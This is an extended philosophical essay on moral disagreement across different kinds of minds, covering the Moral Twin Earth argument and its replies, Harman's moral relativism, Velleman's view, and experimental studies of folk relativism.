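The American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Its inhabitants call this stuff "water". Putnam thought their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. As Väyrynen (2018) explains in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, this is well accounted for by a causal theory of reference, on which the word refers to whatever substance causally regulates the community's use of it. A visitor from Earth who points at a Twin Earth river and says "that isn't water" doesn't contradict the local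 who says "this is water".

Richard Boyd applied a theory of this kind to morality in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988). He held that "good" refers to the natural property that causally regulates its use, meaning that what people say with the word tends, over time, to become roughly true of that property. He thought the property was a cluster of things that satisfy human needs and support one another, such as friendship and cooperation. On this view, people could talk about goodness for centuries before anyone worked out what it was, as they did with water.

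Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in 1991 and 1992 with a thought experiment about Moral Twin Earth, a planet where people use "good" and "right" much as we do. They use these words to reason about well-being, are normally disposed to act on their moral judgments, and usually treat those judgments as overriding when they decide what to do. But a different property regulates their use of the words. On Earth it is a property described by a consequentialist theory, in which right acts are roughly those with the best results, while on Moral Twin Earth it is one described by a deontological theory, in which duties can forbid an act despite its good results. Horgan and Timmons attribute the difference to temperament. Twin Earthlings feel guilt more readily and intensely than we do, and feel sympathy less readily and less intensely.

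Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, retell the story with two characters borrowed from a fighting game. Sonya, from our planet, says "Giving to charity is obligatory." Kano, from the other one, says "Giving to charity is not obligatory." The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the causal theory is right, "obligatory" refers to one property when Sonya uses it and to another when Kano does.
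2. In that case both of them may be speaking truly, and they are talking past each other, like the two people at the river.
3. But they seem to disagree about charity.
4. So the causal theory gives the wrong account of moral words, even if it gives the right account of "water".

Horgan and Timmons think the same recipe works against almost any theory that identifies moral properties with natural ones. In 2009 they applied it to analytic naturalism, which defines a moral word by its place in "folk morality", the moral opinions and practices that ordinary people share. If that means human folk morality, then creatures with a different one lack the concepts of goodness and rightness. Horgan and Timmons call this "objectionably human-centered". On such a theory, Hume's angel could not even wonder whether Hume was a good man.

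### From more guilt to no guilt

The people of Moral Twin Earth feel guilt and sympathy, as we do, and the same things seem to arouse these feelings in them. They differ from us only in degree, roughly as agent B differed from agent A in the earlier table. When Sonya describes the child a donation would feed, she can appeal to some sympathy in Kano. So Hume would have predicted Hare's verdict that the two really disagree. The example shows, at most, that a shared role and similar feelings are together enough for disagreement, not that the shared role would be enough without the feelings.

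Elliott and Isserow give a contrasting case in which the sense of disagreement disappears. Kano's people call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise and "permissible" if it involves going to the gym, and they say that doing what is "obligatory" helps one lose fat and live longer. They seem to be talking only about fitness. But the example changes two things at once, since these people apply the words to different acts and also seem to use them for a different purpose.

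Imagine people who call exactly the same acts "right" as we do but treat this as a mere classification, like sorting acts by the day of the week. They never praise, blame or choose anything because of it. This case supports Hare, because it would be odd to say these people shared our moral opinions even though they would assent to all our moral sentences.

In another imagined community, "wrong" plays the same role but applies to different acts. Its members care about symmetry, as agent C does, and about nothing else that we would call moral. They use "wrong" for whatever spoils a pattern. They give up pleasures to avoid doing wrong, scold their children for it, and refuse to trade with those who persist. One of them tells a human planner that it is wrong to build a hospital on the left bank of a river without building another on the right bank. The planner says that it isn't wrong. Hare would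 call this a disagreement, and Foot would say that only one of them has a moral point of view.

Their recommendations conflict, because the hospital can't be both built and not built, and each can understand which outcome the other is recommending. But they have few arguments that could persuade each other. The planner can point out that her critic has the map upside down, or that he approved an equally lopsided bridge last year. If she mentions the patients, he won't see why they are relevant.

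A malicious community, like agent D, would approve of closing the hospital because patients would suffer. The planner and her opponent have opposite feelings, yet it is more natural here to say that they disagree about the hospital, because both are talking about what happens to the patients. So a shared subject may do more than shared feelings to make two people seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons kept the role, the subject and the feelings nearly constant, and their verdict is much less secure when either the subject or the feelings change completely.

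### Replies that change what disagreement requires

Geirsson (2005), in *Moral twin-earth and semantic moral realism*, agrees with Horgan and Timmons that Boyd's causal version of realism is untenable but denies that their argument shows it. Several other critics question whether two people have to mean the same thing to disagree.

David Copp, in "Milk, Honey, and the Good Life on Moral Twin Earth" (2000), argued that a good translation doesn't have to preserve reference exactly. An English newspaper may call the head of a German town its "mayor", though the office carries different powers from an English mayor's. We might likewise translate the Twin Earth word as "right" because that is the closest word we have. Horgan and Timmons, in "Copping Out on Moral Twin Earth" (2000), replied that his attempt only shows how deep the difficulty is. The comparison does seem incomplete, because two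 people arguing about whether the German is a mayor can stop once they learn how the offices differ, whereas Sonya and Kano would still be arguing about charity.

Copp's "Realist-Expressivism" (2001) offers a better explanation. He holds that a moral word can both ascribe a property and express the speaker's commitment to a standard, much as calling a dog a "cur" both classifies it and expresses contempt. Sonya and Kano could then ascribe different properties, both correctly, while expressing opposed commitments. A realist can accept this, but the conflict then comes from what the two speakers do with the word rather than from what it refers to, which was Hare's point.

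Merli, in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), objects that the example leaves out too much, including whether the two peoples would still differ if they knew more and thought for longer. If they would come to agree, their words may have been tracking one property all along, and a realist can say that they disagreed about it. If they would never agree, it is less clear that they were ever discussing the same thing, and Merli thinks we may have to revise our first impression. He also suggests that realists could treat the moral words as descriptive and give an expressivist account of the final "ought" that settles what a person will do. Sonya and Kano would then conflict when they reached that "ought", even if their moral claims were compatible. Eventual agreement is believable for peoples who differ only in how easily they feel guilt, but nothing suggests that the planner and the lovers of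 symmetry would ever converge.

Plunkett and Sundell argue that people often disagree by using one word in two ways. Suppose two councillors know everything about chess but still quarrel over whether it is a sport. They may be negotiating over how to use "sport", and the quarrel is worth having if the council funds only sports. The missionary and the cannibals might likewise mean different things by "good" and be contesting what that word should cover. This account works best when the parties share a language and something depends on the label. Elliott and Isserow observe that Sonya cares about Kano's failure to see how important it is to give, and doesn't much care which sounds people on another planet attach to which meanings.

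Elliott and Isserow's own reply is that a dispute can be real even if everything said in it is true, because disagreement depends on what the speakers believe. In their example, Kano has told Sonya that a match will start when it next rains. Seeing storm clouds in the east, he says, "The match will begin soon." She answers, "The wind is blowing from the West." The two sentences are compatible, but she has obviously disagreed with him. In the same way, Sonya believes that there are usually weighty reasons to give to charity that have nothing to do with one's own advantage, and Kano believes that there aren't. Neither needs the other's moral concepts to hold these beliefs. Elliott and Isserow suggest that purely self-interested beings without morality could have the concept of a reason, and of what someone ought to do given all the reasons.

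This reply has the advantage of extending to minds that differ in kind. The planner and her critic can have opposite beliefs about where the weightiest reasons lie, even though one thinks only of patients and the other only of symmetry. However, the reply assumes that both mean the same thing by "reason".

### Whether the intuition is evidence

Janice Dowell, in "The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth" (2016), doubts that our impression of Sonya and Kano is evidence about meaning. English speakers are good judges of how to use "water" because they have mastered the word, and Putnam's example relied on that mastery. But nobody on Earth has mastered the language of Moral Twin Earth. Our feeling that its word "right" means what ours does is a guess about a foreign language that happens to sound like English, and we would check it by studying how speakers of that language use the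 word.

Horgan and Timmons could say that they have described that use in some detail, but Dowell argues that a description doesn't make us competent speakers. If she is right, our impressions about the symmetry community are even weaker evidence, since its members differ from us more.

One way around her objection is to leave out the foreigners. Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, presents examples in which a single person discovers a mismatch between her moral beliefs and the facts that, on a theory like Boyd's, fix what her moral words refer to. She keeps her beliefs. Suppose a historian learns that her people's use of "right" has always tracked whatever kept landowners rich. She is unlikely to conclude that keeping landowners rich is right. She will probably conclude that her people have been badly wrong about what is right. This is a judgment about her own word, so Dowell's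 objection doesn't apply to it. (Boyd could say that such a crude influence isn't the kind of regulation he meant.)

It is also unclear how many people share the impression. Wisdom (2021), in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, remarked that after nearly thirty years of replies to the argument, no one had tried to test its core assumption, although psychologists had by then asked people about moral disagreements with extraterrestrials. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, have defended the impression against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to explain it away as unreliable, but their defence doesn't show how widespread the impression is.

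### Properties that attract words

Some realists accept that Sonya and Kano disagree and argue that their words refer to the same property. They rely on David Lewis's idea that natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things, are easier to refer to than others. Philosophers call these properties reference magnets. For example, past use of the word "green" fits both green and "green before the year 2100 or blue afterwards", but it would be absurd to say that the word means the second. Mark van Roojen used Lewis's idea against Moral Twin Earth in 2006, and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson developed it in 2016.

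On this approach, a word refers to the property that best combines naturalness with fit to the word's use. In an invented example, a property's score is the number of acts, out of 100 samples, that it and the word sort the same way, plus a bonus for naturalness. The bonus might be 30 for promoting welfare, 10 for keeping one's duties and 30 for increasing symmetry.

| What "right" might refer to | Earth | Moral Twin Earth | The symmetry community |
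|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting welfare | 90 + 30 = 120 | 75 + 30 = 105 | 50 + 30 = 80 |
| Keeping one's duties | 75 + 10 = 85 | 90 + 10 = 100 | 50 + 10 = 60 |
| Increasing symmetry | 50 + 30 = 80 | 50 + 30 = 80 | 95 + 30 = 125 |

If fit alone settled reference, Earth's word would refer to promoting welfare and Moral Twin Earth's word would refer to keeping one's duties. With the bonus, both words refer to promoting welfare. Sonya and Kano therefore contradict each other, and Kano's people are wrong about 25 of the 100 acts. Their readiness to feel guilt has misled them about rightness, but they are still talking about the same thing as Earth's people.

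The symmetry community's word still refers to symmetry, and it would refer to welfare only if the bonus for welfare were more than 75. But if the bonus were 80, the same would happen to words that have nothing to do with morals. A word that people used for acts done before noon might agree with welfare in half the cases by chance. Welfare would then score 130, while being done before noon, with perfect fit and a bonus of 10, would score only 110. The word would therefore refer to promoting welfare, which is ridiculous. Any bonus large enough to overcome every difference in psychology would have this problem.

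Van Roojen can answer this because he makes a property's attraction relative to a subject. A property that stands out in ethics would attract only words that people use for ethical purposes, so it wouldn't attract the word for mornings. But this answer requires an account of which purposes are ethical. If they are Hare's, commending acts and settling what to do, the property could attract the symmetry community's word, and its speakers may be almost entirely wrong about what is right. If they include Foot's concern with harm and benefit, that community isn't talking about ethics at all. It is also hard to say what would make a moral property natural enough to act as a magnet. Mass qualifies in physics because it explains a great deal about how things move. Rightness would need to qualify on some other basis, and a being that saw no point in welfare would want that basis explained.

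### What is left to ask

Gibbard invented the coherent Caligula, but he also ties the meaning of moral words to feelings. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, he holds that calling an act wrong means accepting norms under which it makes sense for the agent to feel guilty and for others to be angry. A being without guilt or anger could work out when those norms make such feelings appropriate, but it would have no such feelings for the norms to govern.

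Gibbard also thinks that someone who makes a moral claim is asking her hearers to accept it. She may ask this of everyone, or only of people who share enough of her outlook. Gibbard calls a judgment parochial if the speaker claims authority for it only within such a group. A parochial speaker doesn't have to explain why Caligula ought to listen to her. She can still condemn him, try to stop him and discuss him with her neighbours, but she can't claim that her condemnation has any authority for him, so she has no moral case to put to him directly.

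Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) raises a problem for those who want to claim more than this. He imagines two communities whose words, including their most general word for what to do, guide action in the same way but apply to different acts. Suppose we say a valley ought to be flooded to supply a city with water, and the other community says it "ought" not to be, in their sense. Each statement is true in its own language, and both communities know this. Neither has overlooked any fact about the valley, the city or the two languages.

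Asking which concept we ought to use doesn't settle which community has the right one. Perhaps we ought to use ours in our sense of "ought", while they "ought" to use theirs in their sense, which leaves no neutral way to choose. Elliott and Isserow's appeal to the weightiest reasons doesn't help, because the communities may differ about "reason" and "weightiest" as well.

Eklund is mainly concerned with what he calls ardent realists, who believe that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. Their view requires a further fact about who is right, but they can't state that fact without using one side's words. He thinks their best hope is to deny that the case is possible, by arguing that words with the same action-guiding role must refer to the same property. That would turn Hare's idea into a form of realism. A community's word "right" would then refer to that property merely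 because the community used the word to settle what to do, so the community could be wrong about nearly everything it called right. Defenders of this view would also have to explain how the role alone could pick out one property.

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to Timothy Williamson's 2025 book, considers the problem from the point of view of someone who has to act. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know all our normative facts and all those of its inhabitants, but she would still have to decide which set to consult.

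"What shall I do?" is at least a neutral question, because it doesn't use either community's "ought" and anyone who makes choices can ask it, including the Martians, Caligula and the lovers of symmetry. But the two communities answer it by making different decisions. If they live in separate valleys, those decisions need not conflict, just as two diners can order different meals without disagreeing. Gibbard's later book, *Thinking How to Live* (2003), offers a way to make them conflict. It treats a judgment about what someone else ought to do as a plan for what to do in that person's situation, so our plan for the other community's situation would be incompatible with theirs. They could still understand our plan and reject it, so we would have found a disagreement, but nothing in it that either side had to accept.

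## The case that moral demands reach only those who share the motives

In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that some moral judgments apply only to people who can be motivated by the relevant considerations. They don't apply to anyone else, however well that person understands those considerations. If we have a plan for what Caligula should do in his situation, but he has no motive to follow it, then on Harman's view it would be a mistake to tell him that he ought to.

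### Harman's inner judgments

Harman imagines intelligent aliens who land on Earth and care nothing for human life or happiness. The fact that an act would injure one of us gives them no reason to avoid it. He thinks it would sound odd to say that they ought not to attack us, or that attacking us would be wrong of them. We would regard them as terrible enemies, whom we would resist and might have to destroy, but we would not think they were neglecting a duty.

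Harman also gives a human example. A contented employee of Murder, Incorporated was raised to honour the "family" and despise everyone else, and now has orders to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Moral arguments would merely amuse him. We can call him a criminal and send the police after him, but Harman thinks it would be "a misuse of language" to say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt.

Harman calls judgments of this kind inner judgments. We make one when we say that someone ought or ought not to do something, or that it was right or wrong *of* someone to do it. An inner judgment implies that the agent has reasons to act, which the speaker endorses and expects the audience to endorse too. Calling someone evil or an enemy, or calling an institution unjust, doesn't imply this. Harman allows us to say that what Hitler did was wrong, and objects only to saying that it was wrong of Hitler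 to do it, because that sounds "too weak".

Harman uses Stalin, who also killed millions, to argue that the size of the crime doesn't explain why it sounds weak to say that Hitler ought not to have done what he did. An admirer might believe that Stalin dreaded the killings and went ahead in anguish because he expected something worse if he didn't. Someone who accepted this account could say without oddness that Stalin still ought not to have done it. The crime is just as large, but this Stalin, apparently unlike Hitler, felt the force of the considerations against it.

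The evidence from what sounds odd is hard to check because "ought" has several uses. Detectives waiting at the bank might say that the killer ought to be here by now, meaning that they expect him, or that he ought to use the back door, meaning that this would be sensible. Someone else might say that gangsters ought not to go round killing people, meaning that it is terrible that they do. Harman accepts all these sentences but denies that any is an inner judgment. So if a reader reports that "he ought not to kill Ortcutt" sounds natural, Harman can reply that the reader has heard it in one of the other senses.

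He writes the moral "ought" as a relation between four things, Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*). It means roughly that, given agent *A*'s motives *M* and the considerations *C*, the best reasons support *A*'s doing *D*. Speakers usually leave *C* and *M* unstated, much as they call a dog large without adding "for a chihuahua". They sometimes make *M* explicit, as when a man says that a Christian ought to turn the other cheek but that he himself will hit back.

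Harman's argument depends on *M*. He assumes that reasons for action come from an agent's goals, desires or intentions, and that rationality alone cannot supply those reasons. He says that he is assuming Kant was wrong about this and leaves the argument for another occasion. If Kant was right, the visitors do have a reason not to harm us, so it is true that they ought not to, and a Kantian does not need to explain why saying so is odd.

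Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, defends the assumption by comparing morality with law. A legal demand applies to anyone in the territory, whether or not that person has a compelling reason to obey. But he thinks a moral demand applies to someone only if that person accepts it, or would accept it if not for ignorance, a failure to think something through, or a defect such as irrationality or mental illness. He believes some professional killers have none of these excuses and still don't accept the demand not to kill.

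This is a claim about who is answerable to a moral demand. It does not affect the first two levels of moral communication, since the gangster who laughs at a moral argument has presumably understood it.

### Agreement without sympathy

In the 1975 paper, Harman identifies the shared motives with intentions to keep an implicit agreement. They do not have to be sympathy or benevolence. A group has an agreement, in his sense, when each member intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. People reach such agreements by adjusting to one another over time, and nobody has to sign anything or remember having agreed.

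He thinks this explains why most people consider it worse to harm someone than to refuse to help. For example, they think a doctor must not cut up one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. This would be puzzling if morality were based on sympathy, because five deaths are sadder than one. But suppose that each person gives up 2 units of plunder by promising not to harm others. If everyone makes this promise, a weak person who would otherwise lose 10 units to attackers comes out 8 ahead, and a strong person who would otherwise lose 3 comes out 1 ahead, so both have reason to join. A general promise to give all possible help might require the strong person to give up 8 units and bring him only 1, so he will hold out for a weaker promise.

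Loren Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism* (1979), questions whether the rich would accept even a weak principle of aid, because they would nearly always be giving and hardly ever receiving. He also reports Christopher New's objection that a strong, poor man may do better without even a promise not to harm, because he has little to fear from a weak, rich man and much to take from him. In a later reply, *Relativism and Rights* (1980), Lomasky asks why people bargaining over such principles would treat killing infants as a serious harm, when infants have almost nothing to bargain with.

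Whatever its merits as history, the theory suggests that minds of very different kinds could share a morality. A being with no pity could intend to leave humans alone as long as they left it alone. If it kept to this intention out of habit, as Harman says people often do, inner judgments about the being would make sense. But the being must have something to gain. One that nobody could injure would give up its 2 units by making the promise and get nothing back.

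Harman's position has an awkward consequence for moral criticism across societies. He describes two societies with hereditary slavery. In the first, slavery conflicts with other parts of the shared morality, though a myth that the slaves are less than human may hide the conflict. We can tell its slaveholders that they ought to free their slaves, because we can appeal to principles they already hold. In the second society, nothing in the shared morality counts against slavery. We can say that the society is unjust and that slavery ought not to exist there, but not that it was wrong of the slaveholders to own slaves. Harman doubts that many such societies exist, because treating people differently according to their birth is arbitrary. But most people condemn slaveholders without first asking which kind of society the slaveholders lived in. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare,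 a significant disadvantage of Harman's view is that it makes many ordinary moral judgments misuses of language.

### The invulnerable Martians

Harman returns to the visitors in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, a reply to two critics. They are now Martians who are invulnerable to all our weapons, don't care about human beings at all, and have "no reason whatsoever" to refrain from harming them. Harman asked his students whether it might still be wrong of the Martians to harm people, and he describes three ways the conversation can go.

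Some students say straight away that it would not be wrong. Harman takes this as strong evidence that they are relativists.

Others say that it would be wrong and that the Martians have a moral reason to refrain. Harman reminds them of his stipulation that the Martians have no reason at all to refrain. They then withdraw the claim that the Martians have a reason, and when he asks whether an act can be wrong if there is no reason against it, they also withdraw the claim that it would be wrong. He is inclined to think that only a relativist could respond like this.

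A third group also says that it would be wrong, but keeps that answer when reminded of the stipulation. These students say they thought Harman meant that the Martians had no self-interested reason, and they don't see how the Martians could lack a moral one. Harman concludes that these students are not relativists.

The third conversation is the most informative, because it shows what the dispute is about. Those students agree with Harman that wrongness requires a reason, but they reject his stipulation that there is none. The other two conversations are weaker evidence than he suggests. A student might excuse the Martians because she thinks of them as like sharks, which are not subject to morality at all. Harman pointed out in 1978 that a non-relativist can believe that infants are subject to no moral demands. And a student who backs down may only be accepting her teacher's stipulation for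 the sake of argument, as she might accept a story in which three times three is ten.

### Pointless or senseless

Lomasky agrees that remonstrating with the gangster is odd, but thinks Harman is wrong about why. He starts with cases in which a moral "ought" really makes no sense. If a friend's car runs someone over, it is senseless to say the car ought not to have done it. He says the same of a man with severe brain damage who strokes a frightened child's hair in a park and only stares blankly when the father shouts at him.

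The gangster differs from both. If someone said to him, "You ought to kill Ortcutt, so go and get it over with," he would understand and probably agree. Lomasky argues that if this sentence makes sense, its denial should too. Harman could answer that both sentences make sense relative to the gangster's own motives, and that the denial is false relative to them. Someone who told the gangster he ought not to kill Ortcutt would then misuse language only by leaving the motives unstated, which implies that the gangster shares the speaker's. This reply keeps the theory consistent, but it uses the theory to explain away the intuitions that were supposed to support it.

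Lomasky's own explanation of the oddness is that people seldom bother to say what will have no effect. If so, the oddness should disappear when speaking could have an effect. He imagines a bystander who is horrified by murder but also thinks that promises should be kept, and who knows that the killer has promised to kill Ortcutt. It would be sensible to tell this bystander, "He ought not to kill Ortcutt." The bystander might then help to stop the killer, even though the killer's motives haven't changed. Harman would have to take the sentence to mean only that the killing ought not to happen. But the bystander is wondering what the killer should do about his promise, so that reading doesn't answer the bystander's question.

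Even if Lomasky is right about how people talk, the gangster might still have no reason to spare Ortcutt. Harman's opponents have to say that reasons don't depend on motives. Harman discusses a version of this reply by the American philosopher William Frankena, who distinguished motivating reasons from justifying ones. The gangster may lack a reason that could move him but still have one that justifies the claim that he ought to stop.

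Harman objects that nobody has shown that "reason" is ambiguous in this way. He adds that the proposal is circular. If a justifying reason is a reason to think that one ought to do something, and thinking that one ought to do it is thinking that one has a reason to do it, then the definition never explains what a reason to act is. This is a fair objection to that definition, but it doesn't apply to philosophers who refuse to define reasons at all, such as Parfit, who thought that a fact can simply count in favour of an act, whatever the agent wants. Harman and Parfit agree about the gangster's entire psychology but disagree about whether Ortcutt's life counts in favour of sparing him if nothing in that psychology responds to it.

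If Parfit is right, we can truthfully tell the Martians that they ought not to harm us. That would not settle whether we could reasonably blame them for ignoring a fact that cannot move them.

### Velleman on making sense to one another

David Velleman also ties reasons to something in the agent, but to a drive that he thinks all human beings have. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman (2015) starts from the observations that people live by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has shown any one set to be valid for everyone. So he asks how a morality could bind the members of one community and no one else. This is hard to explain because a custom is only a fact about what people do, and a person can often ignore a custom without doing anything wrong.

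Velleman's answer starts from the need to live with other people, which requires understanding them and being understood. Nobody has time to work out a stranger's mind from nothing in the middle of a conversation, so people rely on Davidson's principle of charity and assume that others are largely like-minded. Velleman adds that they then have to live up to the same assumption when others make it about them. A man's neighbours need to tell whether he is joking or angry without asking him, so it helps if he gets angry at the same things as people there generally do. He can have some eccentricities, such as collecting bottle caps, as long as he isn't eccentric about everything. In this way, a community settles on ordinary ways of feeling and acting.

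Velleman claims that these ordinary ways give considerations their weight as reasons. He compares reasons to rocks, which are heavy on Earth and weightless in outer space. A woman's wealth is a reason to admire her in a community that admires the rich, but it may be no reason at all in Greenwich Village, where he says people admire scholars. He says that asking which reasons are the real ones, leaving all perspectives aside, is like asking for directions to Washington Square without saying where you are starting from.

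Velleman expects every community to settle on a way of life that is recognisably moral, though possibly a horrifying version of morality. People everywhere dislike pain and separation, and enjoy company and exercising skill. They also have to coordinate without a manager, which he thinks favours arrangements that benefit everyone involved. He borrows Hume's example of two people in a rowing boat, each with one oar. If either slacks, the boat goes round in circles, so they settle on a level of effort that gets them across without exhausting either of them.

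Velleman writes about human communities, so anything his view implies about other beings is an inference. He says that where the drive toward sociality is absent, there are no reasons for acting at all. A being without that drive would therefore be worse off than Harman's visitors, because it would have no reason even to pursue its own plans. This is hard to believe of a creature looking for bricks to build a tower. Velleman could soften the result, since he also describes a person as a "minimal community" that has to make sense to itself. The tower-builder would then have reasons, but none that anyone else had helped to establish.

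Suppose that humans share a town with beings who do want to be understood, but who feel no pain and can't bear asymmetry. Shared rules of conduct seem possible. Velleman allows that people can coordinate on what to do in certain circumstances whatever they think or feel, so everyone could learn to knock before entering and to leave the town's paired statues alone. After a few generations, the humans might find moving a statue as rude as barging in. Shared attitudes would be harder to achieve. Each side would first guess at the other's attitudes from its own likes and dislikes, and would often be wrong. Humans could learn why a crooked picture upset their neighbours, as people learn about a friend's phobia, but they wouldn't be upset by it themselves.

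Making sense to one another doesn't guarantee decent treatment either, since a slave and a master may understand each other very well. The rowers cooperate because neither can cross alone and both want to reach the other side. If one of them could manage both oars, or enjoyed going in circles, the other could rely much less on the need to coordinate. Velleman's argument therefore supports a shared morality most strongly where the parties depend on each other, which is also where Harman's bargainers would have reached one.

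### Asking people about Pentars

Harman's report of his classes is informal, and he asked the questions himself. Psychologists and philosophers have since asked people about moral disagreement more systematically. They usually describe two people who hold opposite moral opinions and ask whether at least one must be mistaken.

Early results suggested that most people are objectivists, who think that a moral question has a single correct answer. In a study by Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008), 70% of participants said that someone who disagreed with them about a moral statement was surely mistaken. In a 2004 study by Shaun Nichols, participants considered two men who disagreed about whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it. Sarkissian (2016), in *Aspects of Folk Morality*, reports that 57% said one of the men was right and the other wrong, while an earlier paper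 he co-wrote gives the figure as about 78%. Answers also vary widely by topic. Most of Goodwin and Darley's participants treated the wrongness of robbery as a matter of truth and the permissibility of abortion as a matter of opinion.

In the earlier paper, *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected that participants gave objectivist answers because they imagined both parties as people like themselves. Similarly, if someone says January is a winter month and someone else denies it, most people will think one of them is wrong, until they learn that one lives in Australia.

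In the first study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about Horace, who kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and Dylan, who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. The students were told that a classmate thinks these acts are wrong and somebody else thinks they are permissible. For some students, that other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture. The rest read about a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two who disagreed must be wrong.

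Average agreement was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon, which is close to the middle of the scale, and 3.2 for the Pentar. The drop from Sam to the Pentar is about as large as the typical spread of answers within each group, so the answers overlapped considerably. The identity of the other judge accounted for about 16% of the variation in the answers.

American students might simply feel it is rude to criticise other cultures, so the researchers repeated the study with 151 students in Singapore. The pattern was similar but much weaker. It accounted for about 4% of the variation and only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

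When people can compare all the cases side by side, they often stop answering them differently if they think the difference is a mistake. In the third study, 61 students rated all three judges, and the averages were still 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7. A fourth study, with 118 students, also varied who committed the crime. Whether the killer was American or Algerian made little difference overall, but the identity of the judge mattered as before.

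The fifth study tested whether the students would accept any view a Mamilon held, whether moral or factual. Some of the 88 participants considered moral cases, such as a man who robs the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday. Others considered factual ones, such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew there in a helicopter. Agreement that someone must be wrong averaged 3.3 for the moral cases and 5.5 for the factual ones.

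"Wrong" could also mean "unreasonable", so a student who refused to call the Mamilon wrong might only have meant that his upbringing gave him good reason for his opinion. In the last study, the researchers asked some of 90 participants whether at least one belief must be incorrect, and the others whether at least one person must lack good reason for his belief:

| Average agreement (1 to 7) | Moral cases | Factual cases |
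|---|---|---|
| At least one belief must be incorrect | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| At least one person must lack good reason | 4.4 | 3.0 |

The students distinguished whether a view was reasonable from whether it was incorrect. They were more willing to excuse a Mamilon's false belief about Napoleon as reasonable than his opinion about robbery, but they were also more willing to call the belief about Napoleon incorrect.

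### What the answers can show

These studies are the nearest thing to a controlled version of Harman's test, but they test something different. Harman asked whether it would be wrong of a Martian to harm people, whereas Sarkissian and colleagues asked whether a Pentar could be right about a human who kills his child. The killer is not a Pentar in any of the six studies. The results suggest that students relate the correctness of a moral judgment to the standards of the person making it. Harman's inner judgments depend instead on the motives of the person being judged. He held that two relativists normally can't both be right about the same person, because each presupposes that this person accepts the speaker's own morality. He thought that conflicting judgments by people who are not relativists could both be right, each in relation to the speaker's morality, which is closer to what the students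 said.

When a student says that a classmate and a Pentar could both be right, she may think they are talking past each other, as the speakers on Horgan and Timmons's two planets would be on a causal theory of reference. Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe tested this in "Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics" (2018) by asking separately whether two speakers disagree and whether at least one of them must be saying something incorrect. Earlier studies had run these questions together. In some cases, people tended to say that the speakers disagreed but that neither had to be incorrect.

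If people mean this literally, apparent disagreement between two speakers doesn't show that their claims contradict each other. That weakens a standard argument against relativist theories of moral language, including its Moral Twin Earth version. The result fits Hare's view better, since two people can commend incompatible things without either stating a falsehood. Velleman, by contrast, thinks that two sides can't disagree unless at least one is wrong, and that distant communities share too little to disagree. The answers of Khoo and Knobe's participants don't refute him, because the English word "disagree" also covers clashes between what people want.

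In "Misunderstanding Metaethics" (2020), Lance Bush and David Moss argued that most participants do not understand the questions as intended, and that the usual methods are therefore unreliable. A student might say that both could be right because she thinks everyone is entitled to an opinion, or because she suspects that a Mamilon would have heard a different story about Horace. Jennifer Cole Wright, who co-wrote the Pentar studies, and Thomas Pölzler designed a new survey with such worries in mind. In "Anti-Realist Pluralism" (2020), they reported that most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. But a survey that explains the options thoroughly enough to prevent misunderstanding may also teach people a theory they didn't have before. Many of the studies also rely on students, and Sarkissian suggests that people of that age may be unusually inclined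 to relativism.

Even if the answers do reveal what people believe about morality, they would be useful mainly against philosophers such as Michael Smith, who starts from the premise that people ordinarily talk about morality as if moral questions had correct answers. They would not show that moral truth is relative, or even that moral words have a relativist meaning. Harman makes a related point about motion. Someone on Saturn who says that he is moving and someone beside him who says that he is not can both be right, because things move only relative to something else. People made true statements about moving carts for centuries without believing that motion is relative. A person can use a word correctly while holding a false theory about it, and this could be so for "wrong", whether the false theory is relativism or its opposite.

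The story of the Pentars also leaves out what a Pentar means by calling Horace's act "permissible." The Pentar might mean that Pentar rules allow the act, that human rules allow it, or only that it leaves the number of pentagons unchanged. In the first and third cases, the Pentar could be right without contradicting the classmate. In the second, it has made an ordinary mistake about human beings.

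## How alike human moral psychology is, and how different it could have been

Hume's argument requires that human beings differ from one another only in degree. His evidence came from history books and from the Athenians he describes in disguise in "A Dialogue". Anthropologists and psychologists have since looked for exceptions more systematically.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting other people's possessions.

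They used an archive of ethnographies covering 60 societies from around the world. It holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived in each for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Of the 962 resulting observations, 961 were positive. The exception was a report that the Chuuk, who live on islands in the Pacific, admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk valued respect for property.

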